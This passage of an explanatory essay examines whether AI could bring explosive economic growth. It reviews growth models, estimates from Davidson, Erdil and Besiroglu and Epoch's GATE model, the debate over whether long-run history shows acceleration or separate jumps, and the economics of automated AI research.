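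The figures add up to slightly more than 100 because he rounded them. He gives a slowdown the highest probability of the four outcomes because he mostly agrees with Jones about what would happen without advanced AI.

He reached the first figure by multiplying three probabilities: 45 percent that AI will be able to do any remote job by 2080, 80 percent that such AI would have a strong tendency to cause explosive growth, and 75 percent that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. The product is 27 percent, and he added a little for the chance of explosive growth without AI. He warned that on another day he might have said 15 percent or 60 percent, and the report's main conclusion is only that the probability exceeds 10 percent.

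Davidson's 45 percent estimate dates from 2021, when AI could do much less. Someone now sure that such AI will arrive by 2080 would get 60 percent from his other two numbers. His later work is mostly about whether automating AI research could set off an explosion, including a 2025 paper with Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek.

### How fast machines can build machines

The simplest version of the argument needs no new ideas at all. If machines do all the work, twice as many machines produce twice as much, and

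growth rate = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose people save 25 percent of output and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. If producing $1 of output a year takes $3 of machines, saving adds 0.25/3, or 8.3 percent, to the stock of machines each year. Subtracting the 5 percent that wears out leaves growth of 3.3 percent a year, about as fast as the world economy grows now. If producing $1 of output a year takes only $1 of machines, the economy grows by 20 percent a year.

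| Machines needed for $1 of yearly output | Growth if people save 25% | Growth if people save 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| $2 | 7.5% | 15% |
| $1 | 20% | 35% |
| $0.70 | 31% | 52% |

Full automation would therefore produce explosive growth only if the machines were also cheap relative to what they produce. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts US capital at about $70 trillion, and the country produces about $29 trillion a year. At that ratio of output to capital, growth would be 5.4 percent if machines could take over every job at no extra cost. Machines that replace workers will cost something, so reaching 30 percent requires them to be much more productive for their price than today's capital.

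The saving rate might also change. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek point out that returns on investment would rise, which could make people save more or less. They show that if the machines keep improving, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating, under standard assumptions about how people value future consumption.

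### Growth without limit and growth to infinity

Steady improvement in the machines makes the growth rate rise. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of explosion. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In the second, output reaches infinity in finite time, as in Roodman's equation. The table gives their four examples in the notation used so far, leaving out constants; s is the saving rate, d is depreciation and g is the growth rate of A.

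| What AI does | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All production of goods | growth of Y = g + s × A − d | Growth rises without limit if A keeps growing |
| All research | growth of A = K × A^(−β) | Infinity in finite time if β is below 1 |
| Part of both | Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α) and growth of A = K^ξ × A^(−β) | Infinity in finite time if ξ is above β × (1 − α) |
| Improvement of its own intelligence, C | growth of C = C^a | Infinite intelligence in finite time if a is above 0 |

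In the first example, A is output per unit of capital from the earlier formula. If A starts at one third and rises by 2 percent a year, growth starts at 5.3 percent and takes about 70 years to reach 30 percent, compared with about 12 years if A rises by 10 percent a year. The timing depends heavily on the pace of technological improvement, which the example assumes.

In the second example, growth reaches that pace because capital does the research, while people still make the goods. Better technology raises output, which funds more capital, and more capital speeds up research. This loop is strong enough for this only if β is below 1, but Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is 3.1 for the US economy.

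Growth can explode without complete automation. In the third example, α is the share of production tasks that machines do and ξ is their share of research tasks. If the two shares are equal and β is 3.1, growth explodes once machines do more than about 76 percent of the tasks. Charles Jones notes on his copy that the published proof contained a mistake, but Philip Trammell supplied a correct proof and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro later found another.

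That 76 percent depends on an elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly one. Aghion and colleagues find that if the elasticity is even slightly lower, growth explodes only when machines can do every task, because any tasks left to humans limit growth.

The fourth example is the "intelligence explosion" of science fiction and some AI researchers, in which an AI redesigns itself ever faster. Output need not follow, because physical work is also essential. It would follow if intelligence also sped up research on physical technology, P:

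yearly improvement in P = C^b × F(K, L)

If b is above zero, P explodes along with C. Aghion and colleagues offer this as a possibility and add that laws of nature might set a maximum for P.

They also describe how AI could slow growth. Suppose an innovation takes two steps, and AI speeds up the first while people must still do the second. Innovations then displace one another sooner, so each earns profits for a shorter time and people have less reason to work on the second step. In the extreme case, the reward for human research falls to zero and growth gradually stops. The slowdown follows from the same Schumpeterian logic that Aghion uses to explain ordinary growth, and more computing power would not prevent it.

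### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek find that it matters a great deal which part of the economy machines take over. Automating production alone raises growth sharply in nearly every model they review, provided that the machines can copy themselves at a reasonable cost. Automating research alone has a less certain effect. If capital replaces researchers and grows in line with output, and people still produce the goods, then

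growth rate of A = A^(−β) × K^λ = A^(λ−β) × L^λ

again leaving out constants. Growth explodes if λ is larger than β. Since Bloom and colleagues put λ/β at about a third, it does not, and long-run growth merely rises from a third of population growth to a half. With population growing by 1 percent a year, that means 0.5 percent instead of 0.33 percent.

The short run could look very different. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software became as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months. A surge in research could last for years before diminishing returns slowed it, and might produce the machines that automate everything else.

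Once machines do both production and research, whether growth explodes no longer depends on β. More machines do more research, which makes machines more productive and lets them build new machines faster. In Trammell and Korinek's main model, this gives hyperbolic growth however hard ideas are to find, so long as research uses some capital. A high β only slows the process. In the models that Davidson studied, growth could take a few decades to climb to 30 percent even after robots were able to replace every worker.

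Trammell and Korinek add that full automation may come eventually even without a sudden advance in AI. If someone can build machines that do all human work, even at a high price, rising wages will one day make them worth buying.

### Three routes to 30 percent

Erdil and Besiroglu try to quantify the argument, starting with the loop from machines to ideas and back. Some economists doubt that doubling all the machines would double output, so Erdil and Besiroglu ask how far short of doubling output could fall with growth still hyperbolic. They let output depend on K^x and find that growth is hyperbolic if x + λ/β is above one. With λ/β at 0.32, x can be as low as 0.68, so growth could be hyperbolic even if doubling the machines raised output by only about 60 percent.

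The second route works without any technological progress. AI workers join human ones, and the economy invests in both AI workers and ordinary capital. Growth then exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ (saving rate)^(10/7) × $150,000

At a saving rate of 25 percent, an AI worker must cost no more than about $21,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost at $15,000, which would require a saving rate of only 20 percent. They use 2023 hardware prices and assume that AI software is as efficient as the brain, which they take to perform about 10^15 calculations a second.

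This result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the brain performs ten times as many calculations, which is within the range of serious estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to save their entire income. The formula also ignores depreciation, and if capital loses 30 percent of its value each year, the required saving rate doubles to about 40 percent. The $15,000 also doesn't include a body. Industrial robots cost around $100,000 each, and if every AI worker needed one, people would have to save more than three quarters of their income. But the price of computing had been halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold underestimate of the cost of computation would delay the result by eight or nine years.

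The third route is a very large level effect. Suppose machines become so good at most tasks that only a fraction f of them still limits output, and all other resources move to those tasks. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

With f at a tenth and σ at 0.5, the economy becomes 100 times as large. Whether that counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. Growth averages 30 percent a year if the increase takes 17 years, and less than 10 percent if it takes 50. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of their three arguments, partly because no one knows what f would be.

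Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". This is higher than Davidson's 30 percent, although both estimates draw on much the same growth theory.

### Epoch AI's model of the whole loop

The research group Epoch AI combined these mechanisms in the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, a simulation with three linked parts described in *GATE* (2025). In the first, investment in chips, data centres and research produces "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second turns this into automation. Training larger models increases the share of human tasks that AI can do, and running more copies adds digital workers to each task. The third calculates how much the economy produces with people, digital workers and ordinary capital, and some of that output is reinvested in AI.

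Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only about 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. These results surprised them because tasks in the model substitute poorly for one another (σ is about 0.6), so the tasks AI has not automated limit output.

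A partly automated economy could not sustain 20 percent growth without continuing to automate more tasks or add more capital. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, even infinitely productive machines in 30 percent of tasks would make output only about 2.5 times as large, which is five years of growth at 20 percent. The result therefore depends on how quickly automation spreads.

Automation spreads quickly in GATE because investment is enormous. A single planner, rather than separate firms and investors, chooses investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. By default, the planner knows exactly what AI spending will achieve. For 2025 the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho contrast this with the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. They suggest the world may be investing too little, but admit that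 they cannot fully explain the gap and that investors may see something the model leaves out.

The default settings also give growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "far too aggressive to be plausible", so they tested a more cautious version. It assumes that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers do not move to other tasks. Growth in this version is 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it still passes 30 percent at around full automation.

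That makes the general result more robust than the dates. But all versions of *GATE* assume that enough computing power will eventually automate every task, including physical ones, and the model does not represent robots separately. It does include the costs of expanding capital quickly. It leaves out all technological progress unrelated to AI, which lowers its growth rates.

### Benjamin Jones's doubts

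Benjamin Jones, the Northwestern economist who wrote the 2019 paper with Aghion and Charles Jones, reviewed Davidson's report and found growth of 30 percent very unlikely. He objected first to the historical argument. Davidson had reasoned that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, and might do so again. Jones pointed out that the ratio depends on the starting point. If ancient growth was 0.03 percent, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase was infinite. The record reliably shows only that growth rose by about three percentage points.

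Davidson partly agreed, but answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out growth of 3 percent. That is a fair reply to someone who calls 30 percent growth impossible, but it isn't a reason to expect such growth. The case therefore has to rest on the mechanism by which AI would speed up growth.

Jones also asked what such growth would involve. Twenty-five years of it would make people about 700 times richer, whereas Americans today are only about 100 times richer than people at the edge of starvation. Firms would have to scrap and replace their equipment continually, and the owners of old equipment and the workers who run it would try to stop them. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not shorten anyone's commute.

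Davidson replied that some large gains need little new infrastructure. AI could give everyone expert medical and legal advice, or guide a less skilled worker through a repair. If everyone alive consumed $1 million worth of goods and services a year, world output would be about 100 times as large, a level that growth of 30 percent a year would reach in 18 years. Jones objected that this is partly catch-up growth. Poor countries have failed to adopt existing technology because of problems such as corruption and conflict, and he saw no argument that AI would solve them. Davidson thought AI could at least make up for a shortage of skills.

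They also disagreed about how much partial automation could raise income. Jones calculated that infinitely productive AI in half of all tasks would raise it by only 50 percent. Davidson, using a σ of two thirds, calculated that income would quadruple. Jones's answer corresponds to a σ of about 0.37 in the same formula, so a modest difference in one uncertain number accounts for most of the gap.

Jones and Davidson disagreed less about how long such growth could last. Jones found a decade of 30 percent growth more plausible than sustained growth at that rate, and Davidson agreed that longer periods of such growth are less plausible. Ten years of it would make the economy almost 14 times as large.

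## Whether history shows one accelerating trend or a few separate jumps

Roodman's projections, and part of Davidson's case for explosive growth, depend on the claim that the growth rate has tended to rise with the size of the economy. If so, the steady growth of recent decades is an exception that needs explaining. But the growth rate may instead have jumped when people took up farming, jumped again when they industrialised, and stayed roughly constant in between. Steady growth would then be normal, and two past jumps would be little help in predicting a third. Nobody seems to dispute that growth has been by far the fastest in the industrial era, as Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out, but that is consistent with either history.

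### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has worked out the idea of separate jumps in the most detail. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides the last two million years into "modes", each with a constant doubling time. His preferred version has three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time of output | Growth per year | Became the larger part of the economy | Doublings of output it added |
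|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

A new growth mode begins as a small sector that grows much faster than the rest of the economy. For a long time the sector is too small to affect total growth, but eventually it dominates it. Hanson's tentative example is science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double.

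He fitted the model to 54 estimates of world output. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, the two modes add up. A higher *a* makes the economy switch abruptly to whichever mode is larger, and an *a* close to zero makes the change very gradual. In the best fit, *a* is 2.4 for the change to farming, which makes sense because hunters and farmers competed for the same land. For the change to industry, *a* is 0.094, so the transition takes centuries. This is why industry becomes the larger mode only in 2020, and why its doubling time in the fit is shorter than any the world economy has yet achieved.

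A second version adds up four growth modes, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson finds the 58-year mode hard to interpret and suspects it is there only to make the transition slower. Both versions have an average error below 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2004. But each version has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has about three, so some of the improvement was inevitable.

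Hanson forecast the next growth mode by assuming that it would resemble the earlier ones. He also included an older mode, the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. From brains to hunting, hunting to farming and farming to industry, the doubling time shortened by factors of about 150, 250 and 140. Another change of that size would cut industry's doubling time from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The abstract of a later version gives a doubling time of days.

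The date is harder to predict. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the doublings that took place while each mode was dominant gives 2067 or 2075, or 2120 if the comparison is with brains. Hanson also checked what he would have predicted from data ending in 1900. His preferred version gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000. Output actually grew 37-fold, much closer to the four-mode version's prediction of 35-fold.

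### A sample of two or three

As Hanson acknowledges, brain size is not output, so the economic record contains only two transitions. With so few, the forecast depends on whether one measures time in years or in doublings of output. Two transitions in two million years imply roughly a 1-in-10,000 chance of another this century. But a transition came after every eight or nine doublings of output, and by that measure the next is overdue.

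The forecast speed is just as sensitive. In the four-mode version, which fits almost as well, the next doubling time could be anywhere from 18 days to four years. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19 percent a year, which is below Davidson's threshold. Davidson argues more modestly from the same history that growth has sped up before, so even people who trust no model of why it did should give some probability to its happening again.

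Roodman revisited Hanson's model in 2020 and found it odd if taken literally, because it implies that every growth mode existed from the start, at a tiny size, among our ape-like ancestors. In about 1300, for example, the 15-year mode would have produced less than one dollar of output a year for the whole world. Hanson's alternative explanation is that a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size. This avoids the problem, but his equation does not include it.

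In a comment on a critique of his own model, Roodman adds that he has seen no simple theory that generates such jumps. He also extends Hanson's logic. If a mode with a two-week doubling time also lasted eight or nine doublings, it would be over in about four months, the next would double output every two hours or so, and output would reach infinity almost immediately afterward. Averaged over Hanson's two economic transitions, the growth rate rose roughly with the 0.9th power of output, which is a stronger scale effect than Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. Separate jumps therefore don't rule out a singularity unless the jumps have stopped, a possibility to which Roodman gives significant weight.

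### Garfinkel's doubts about smooth acceleration

Roodman was answering a critique by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) examines whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. Everyone agrees that growth sped up around that time, but if it followed a long hyperbolic trend, the acceleration should also appear in the thousands of years before.

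Garfinkel found very little sign of an accelerating trend in population data that end in 1700. He estimated the scale effect, B, at between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth. Adding the modern period makes B clearly positive, but this does little to prove a continuous acceleration. A single lasting jump in the growth rate, such as from 0.1 percent a year before 1800 to 3 percent since, would also make B positive.

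Roodman made two objections. First, Garfinkel had often tested whether growth was proportional to size, with B at 1, although any B above zero eventually leads to a singularity. Second, a curve of the wrong shape usually leaves errors that go in the same direction for long periods, and Kremer had checked for these. The first objection seems right, and it weakens Garfinkel's case, since values of B like 0.3 fit his early data well. The second helps Roodman less, because his own model fails that kind of check.

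Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition is at least about as plausible as a noisy hyperbolic trend, but that the early figures are too poor to decide between them.

### How the ancient figures were made

Most long-run population figures come from one book, the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). They wrote of their figures that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers.

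Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, reconstructed their methods. Where they had a census, they often worked backwards from it using round numbers. Their figures for Austria rise by exactly 250,000 people every fifty years from 1650 to 1800. Elsewhere they guessed how many people each kind of economy could support, or copied growth rates between countries they thought similar. In their estimates, about 35 percent of countries have the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. According to Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, they based their estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on the density of present-day gorillas.

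McEvedy and Jones also adjusted figures to fit the curve they expected. They preferred a low world population total for the year 1 because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted. Anyone who fits a curve to these data will partly recover the one McEvedy and Jones expected.

The evidence that population growth accelerated before 1500 depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. In Roodman's data, that estimate is 168 million, and population grew by about 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.064 percent a year from then until 1500. If the population in the year 1 was instead 252 million, the rates become 0.041 and 0.037 percent, which show no acceleration. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who otherwise defends the accelerating trend, accepts that an error of this size is quite possible.

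Using several sources does not help much, because later authors mostly borrowed from earlier ones. Angus Maddison changed only 23 percent of McEvedy and Jones's figures for the year 1000 and 40 percent of those for 1500. Combining sources can also create false changes in the data. Collins, in *World population 500BC*, traces an apparent surge before 400 BCE to a single figure taken from a different author.

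Ancient incomes are even less certain. Maddison's approach assumes output per person stayed near subsistence before 1500. Brad De Long, whose output series Hanson used, inferred incomes from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of world population growth went with about $1,165 more output per person. De Long assumed the same relationship held earlier. Population grew by 0.07 percent a year between 5000 BCE and 1345, so his formula puts average income only about $80 above the level at which population growth would stop. He writes that "we can make data up out of thin air" by this kind of inference in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*, a 1998 paper that Equitable Growth reprinted in 2014.

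Skeletons give some support to De Long's formula for estimating income per person from population growth. Men in farming societies before industry stood about 63 inches tall on average, compared with 69 today, which fits long-lasting poverty. But the formula means that population enters the estimates of ancient output twice, once directly and once through income per person. If a bad guess makes population grow too fast in some century, estimated income in that century will be too high as well. De Long also multiplied growth in output per person since 1800 by four to allow for new kinds of goods. Spread over two centuries, this adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to modern growth and nothing to earlier growth, so it makes the acceleration in Hanson's data steeper.

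The usual margins of error in curve fitting are too narrow because they treat each figure as a separate observation, when many are interpolations or copies. Roodman checked his results by raising or lowering all his figures together, but this does not cover errors that change the shape of the curve.

A few facts do not depend on these tables. Newberry cites genetic research that found population growth rose fivefold when farming began, which supports at least one early acceleration. But *The lost millennium* shows, in more than one dataset, that population grew more slowly between the years 1 and 1000 than in the millennia just before. If the underlying trend were smooth, it would take a large run of bad luck to produce that slowdown.

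### Theories in which industry arrives once

Economists have also built models in which growth changes regime once. Among the most complete is Oded Galor and David Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997), which begins with a world where technology improves slowly and extra output supports a larger population. In that world, children learn all they need by watching their parents, so schooling is worth little.

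A larger population produces more ideas, however, and technological progress gradually speeds up. Parents' knowledge then goes out of date sooner, and education becomes worthwhile because it helps people cope with unfamiliar methods. Educated children improve technology faster, which makes education more valuable still. At first, families use their higher incomes both to have more children and to educate them. Later, education becomes so valuable that they choose to have fewer children and give them more schooling, and population growth falls.

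England followed this order fairly closely. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900. Yearly births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. The model keeps Kremer's link between population and ideas, so growth accelerates for a long time before industrialization. But this acceleration eventually makes large families less attractive, which brings it to an end.

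Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (2002) leaves out that link. In its model, people can produce goods by an old method that needs land or a new one that needs only labour and capital. Both methods improve at constant rates. For a long time the new one is too unproductive to be worth using, so everyone depends on a fixed supply of land. If land's exponent in the production function is 0.3, doubling the number of people and machines raises output by only 62 percent, so output per person falls by 19 percent. Population growth therefore cancels out most improvements.

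Once the new method becomes profitable, workers and capital move into it, and land no longer limits growth. Output per person starts to grow steadily, although technological progress has not sped up in either method. On this theory there is no accelerating trend to extrapolate. The economy could escape the land constraint only once, and a comparable change now would require production to stop depending on labour, which Davidson thinks AI might bring about.

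### When English productivity began to grow

These theories need a date for the start of modern growth, and England has the best early records. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate productivity from wages and population, which are much better documented than output. Their simplest version is

wage = constant × A × (land / workers)^α

where A is productivity and α now measures how strongly crowding lowers wages. Plague halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose because each remaining worker had more land. As the population recovered, wages fell again. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Higher productivity would have meant higher wages for the same population, so there had apparently been no lasting progress in over three centuries. During the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise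 together.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth in England was zero before 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. Much of the faster output growth during the industrial revolution came from land becoming less important to production as steam replaced energy grown in fields and forests. This is close to Hansen and Prescott's account, but they treat the change as a switch between production methods, and the English estimates also show some rise in productivity growth.

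The start of productivity growth around 1600 looks more like a jump than a smooth acceleration, but two centuries later the rate was only about half a percent a year, which is slow for a jump. The estimates also cannot rule out an earlier trend of very slow progress, which Kremer's data imply for 1200 to 1500. The date is disputed too, since Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find slow growth in British output per person from 1270 onwards.

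### The evidence since 1950

World output has doubled about four times since 1950, and it doubled between seven and eight times from 10,000 BCE to 1500. If the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, doublings matter more than years, so the last 75 years provide over half as much evidence as the earlier period. Under a continuous trend, the growth rate should have risen substantially over those four doublings, but it didn't. Christiano counts this, along with slow growth in the first millennium, as the main evidence against such a trend.

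Hanson's preferred version also fits recent growth poorly. It implies average growth of about 5.5 percent a year since 2000, but actual growth was 3.5 percent, or a little over 4 percent with De Long's allowance for new goods. Hanson's four-mode version comes closer, implying steady growth of about 4.7 percent.

Christiano's best argument for the trend is that growth rose in stages before 1950, from under 0.2 percent a year before 1500 to nearly 2 percent in the early twentieth century. A sudden switch between two constant rates fits that pattern poorly. Garfinkel replies that a real transition would be messy, since maize and potatoes from the Americas boosted population in the Old World and industry reached different countries at different times. This is reasonable, but a jump that can last four centuries and take any shape is hard to distinguish from a trend.

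Davidson attributes the missing acceleration to falling birth rates, which broke the loop between output and population. The timing is about right for the world as a whole, since population growth peaked in 1968 and output growth stopped rising at about the same time. His explanation also rests on direct observation, unlike most claims about ancient growth. But if it is right, the accelerating trend describes only the past. Galor and Weil's model includes the same fall in births but treats it as the end of the transition, so the birth rate cannot show which history is correct. Both explanations imply that growth will not accelerate again by itself, and the curve does not predict when something might restart the acceleration.

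### What new data could decide

An independent measure of growth between about 5000 BCE and 1500 would be the most useful evidence, because a single accelerating trend implies that growth rates rose during that period, while separate jumps imply that they stayed roughly constant. Archaeologists can estimate regional populations by counting how many remains, such as charcoal and bones, date from each century. Garfinkel interprets several of these series as showing a spurt when intensive farming began. Christiano objects that researchers may be choosing the start of intensive farming to match the spurt, and that a change in how people live also changes what remains they leave, which could alter the counts even if the population stayed the same. Researchers could address the first objection by dating the change in farming from seeds and tools before looking at the population curve.

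Wage and population records from outside England could show whether productivity was flat elsewhere before it took off. China's long population series could also help, and Christiano thinks it is the only existing series that could be informative by itself. Guinnane suspects that economists' willingness to use McEvedy and Jones's population estimates has discouraged work on records like these.

Total output would be a late signal of a future transition. If Hanson is right, the next mode will first appear as a small sector with a very short doubling time. Christiano gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every one to two years. While it is a thousandth of the economy, it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, too little to notice in world output figures. By the time it reaches a tenth of the economy, it adds at least 5 points.

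## Whether automated research can outrun diminishing returns

AI research is a small sector, but a new acceleration would probably appear there first. AI companies already use their systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation. If AI takes over the rest of that work, research effort will no longer depend on how many people are available and could grow with the supply of chips and the quality of the software. Ideas would still get harder to find, so growth would speed up only if research effort rose faster than the difficulty.

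### Why self-improvement alone fades

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power. The idea production function for software is

growth rate of S = R^λ × S^(−β)

where R is research effort. As in the rest of the economy, if R stays the same and β is above zero, growth slows as S rises, so there is no explosion.

Automation matters because it makes R depend on S. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the step that several recent models share. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour equals computing power, C, times the efficiency of the software. Then R = C × S, and

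growth rate of S = C^λ × S^(λ−β)

Even with a fixed number of chips, growth now accelerates if β is below λ. The table shows how many times better the software becomes, assuming that λ is 1 and that software is improving at a rate of threefold a year when AI takes over.

| Years after AI takes over | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | no finite value | 243 | 6.5 |

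If β is 0.5, the singularity comes after 1.8 years. Ord points out that this is an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since S measures only how efficiently AI does its work. AI could also work on making itself smarter, so the formula may understate what is possible.

### The condition for an explosion

Better software is only one way to get more AI labour. Faster chips also provide more of it, and so does a richer economy that can afford to buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put these together in a model where progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if

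f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does: f_Y in producing goods, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in all other research. Each β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in its field when λ = 1, and 1−α is labour's share of income.

To see where the terms come from, suppose the amount of AI labour rises by 1 percent.

- Production of goods rises by f_Y percent, which pays for f_Y percent more chips.
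- Software research effort rises by f_S percent, which eventually makes software f_S/β_S percent better.
- Hardware research effort rises by f_H percent, which eventually makes chips f_H/β_H percent faster.
- Other research raises general technology by f_A/β_A percent. Output rises by more than that, because some of the extra output goes into machines that raise output again. Dividing by labour's share accounts for this.

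More chips, faster chips and better software all add to AI labour. If together they add more than the original 1 percent, each round is larger than the one before.

The next table uses a β of 1 for software, along with Bloom and colleagues' estimates of 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole economy. Labour's share is two thirds.

| Where AI does the work | Share of tasks at which growth explodes |
|---|---|
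| Everywhere | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | 100% (borderline) |

These thresholds are surprisingly low because hardware has such a small β. If AI did every task everywhere, the four terms would add up to about 7.5, and hardware would account for 5 of that. If β for hardware were 1, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13 to 29 percent, and automating hardware research alone would be borderline.

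Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation based on recent AI trends. With software research fully automated and AI doing 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, it reached a singularity within six years. The left side of the condition is then about 1.32, of which software contributes 1. If β for software were 1.5 instead of 1, the total would be 0.99 and growth would not explode. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough, but an error of that size in β could overturn it.

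### How hard software research is

Nobody observes β for software directly. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, and λ is again 1, β is the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of both growth rates.

Efficiency here means how little computing power a given level of performance requires. The computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort as a whole tripled each year, and the last column below follows from that assumption. Pretraining is the first stage of training,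 when a model learns to predict text.

| Improvement in efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Implied β for software |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 2.7 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 1.2 |
| 3 times | Pretraining in general | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 0.9 |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 0.5 |

The estimates of β range from one at which automated software research would explode by itself to one at which it would fade quickly. If effort had doubled each year instead of tripling, every β in the table would be more than a third lower. The estimates also rely mostly on models from 2024 or earlier, because companies have since published little about the computing power they use.

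If new methods help mainly when there is a lot of computing power, part of what looks like better software is a benefit of having more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better method makes no difference until training runs are large enough to exploit it. In that case, automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would soon stop making progress, however clever they were. But companies may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to build large models. Researchers who knew that no more chips were coming might look for different methods.

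AI is also likely to speed up some parts of the work more than others, which could produce a spurt of progress that then runs out. Suppose training has two necessary steps, each of which uses half the computing power. If AI reduces the computing power needed for one step to zero, training becomes twice as efficient, and any further gain has to come from the other step.

### Whether chips limit the researchers

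AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. A company could run a million virtual researchers and still be held back by a lack of computing power for their experiments.

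How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiments. If it were 0.5 and the two were equally important, a hundred times as many researchers on the same chips would only about double research output. If it were 1, each input would matter in proportion to its share of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With that share and an elasticity of 1, ten times as much research labour would multiply research output by only 2.2. Even fully automating the researchers' work would then raise f_S in the explosion condition to only about a third, so software research could not explode alone unless its β was below a third.

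Better software could relax the limit, since a more efficient training method lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size. That would not help much if experiments must grow along with the largest models, and it is unclear whether they must. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to estimate how well each substitutes for the other, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

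A shortage of chips is a serious objection to an explosion driven by software alone. The objection is weaker if AI also improves chips and higher output pays for more of them, but that route is slower because building chips takes time.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI already speeds up its own development enough for the process to sustain itself. They leave out hardware and the wider economy, which would respond more slowly. They measure AI's capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

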